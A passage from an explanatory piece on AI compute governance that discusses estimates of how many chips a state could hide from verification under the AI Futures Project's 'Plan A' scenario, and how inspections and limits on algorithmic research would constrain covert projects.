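The percentages are only illustrative when applied to the smaller totals, because the AI Futures Project estimated them for the conditions in its scenario. Even so, the lowest figure in the table is twice Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10,000 chips. An owner with 200,000 chips could also divide them among twenty sites, with 10,000 at each.

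A reader in the same discussion gives the median estimate as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is 0.75 percent of the scenario's 200 million and about the middle of the range. A reply explains that this figure is before accounting for detection, so it may not describe quite the same quantity as the range. One branch of the scenario assumes a smaller covert project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent.

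The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. *Introducing Plan A*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that most chips are in data centers too large to hide, and that investigators could trace most of the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chip maker TSMC. Koopmanschap and Barten's remainder of about a million chips is 5 percent of the total in their data, more than three times the share that the project expects to miss. The two figures are compatible because Koopmanschap and Barten used public information, while the project assumes that the governments and companies share their records.

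The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. If China withheld records or began diverting chips several years earlier, the hidden share could be larger. The team also acknowledges substantial uncertainty. *Additional research for Plan A* says that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects, and the team thinks further work could improve the analysis considerably. The interval of 0.1 to 1.4 percent is best read as a group of forecasters' considered judgment, since there has been no actual attempt at diversion under an agreement to test it against.

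A state could have strong but ambiguous evidence of a hidden project long before it had unambiguous evidence, and challenge inspections are meant for that situation. In the scenario, the parties become confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, partly because they have better lie detectors and ways to check AI work without exposing secrets. The authors think a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents would very likely be detected even without those advances, though they are less sure.

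Plan A is also meant to make a hidden cluster less useful. According to a reply in the discussion, algorithms spread to covert projects but computing power does not, so the plan lets lawful computing grow while restricting research on better algorithms. A secret project with 0.25 percent of the world's chips would then fall far behind the declared ones. This supports judging a hidden cluster by its share of the world's computing instead of its absolute size, but the argument would not hold under an agreement that shut down most lawful data centers. If those still open ran only a million H100-equivalents in total, a hidden cluster of 100,000 would have a tenth as much computing as all of them together.
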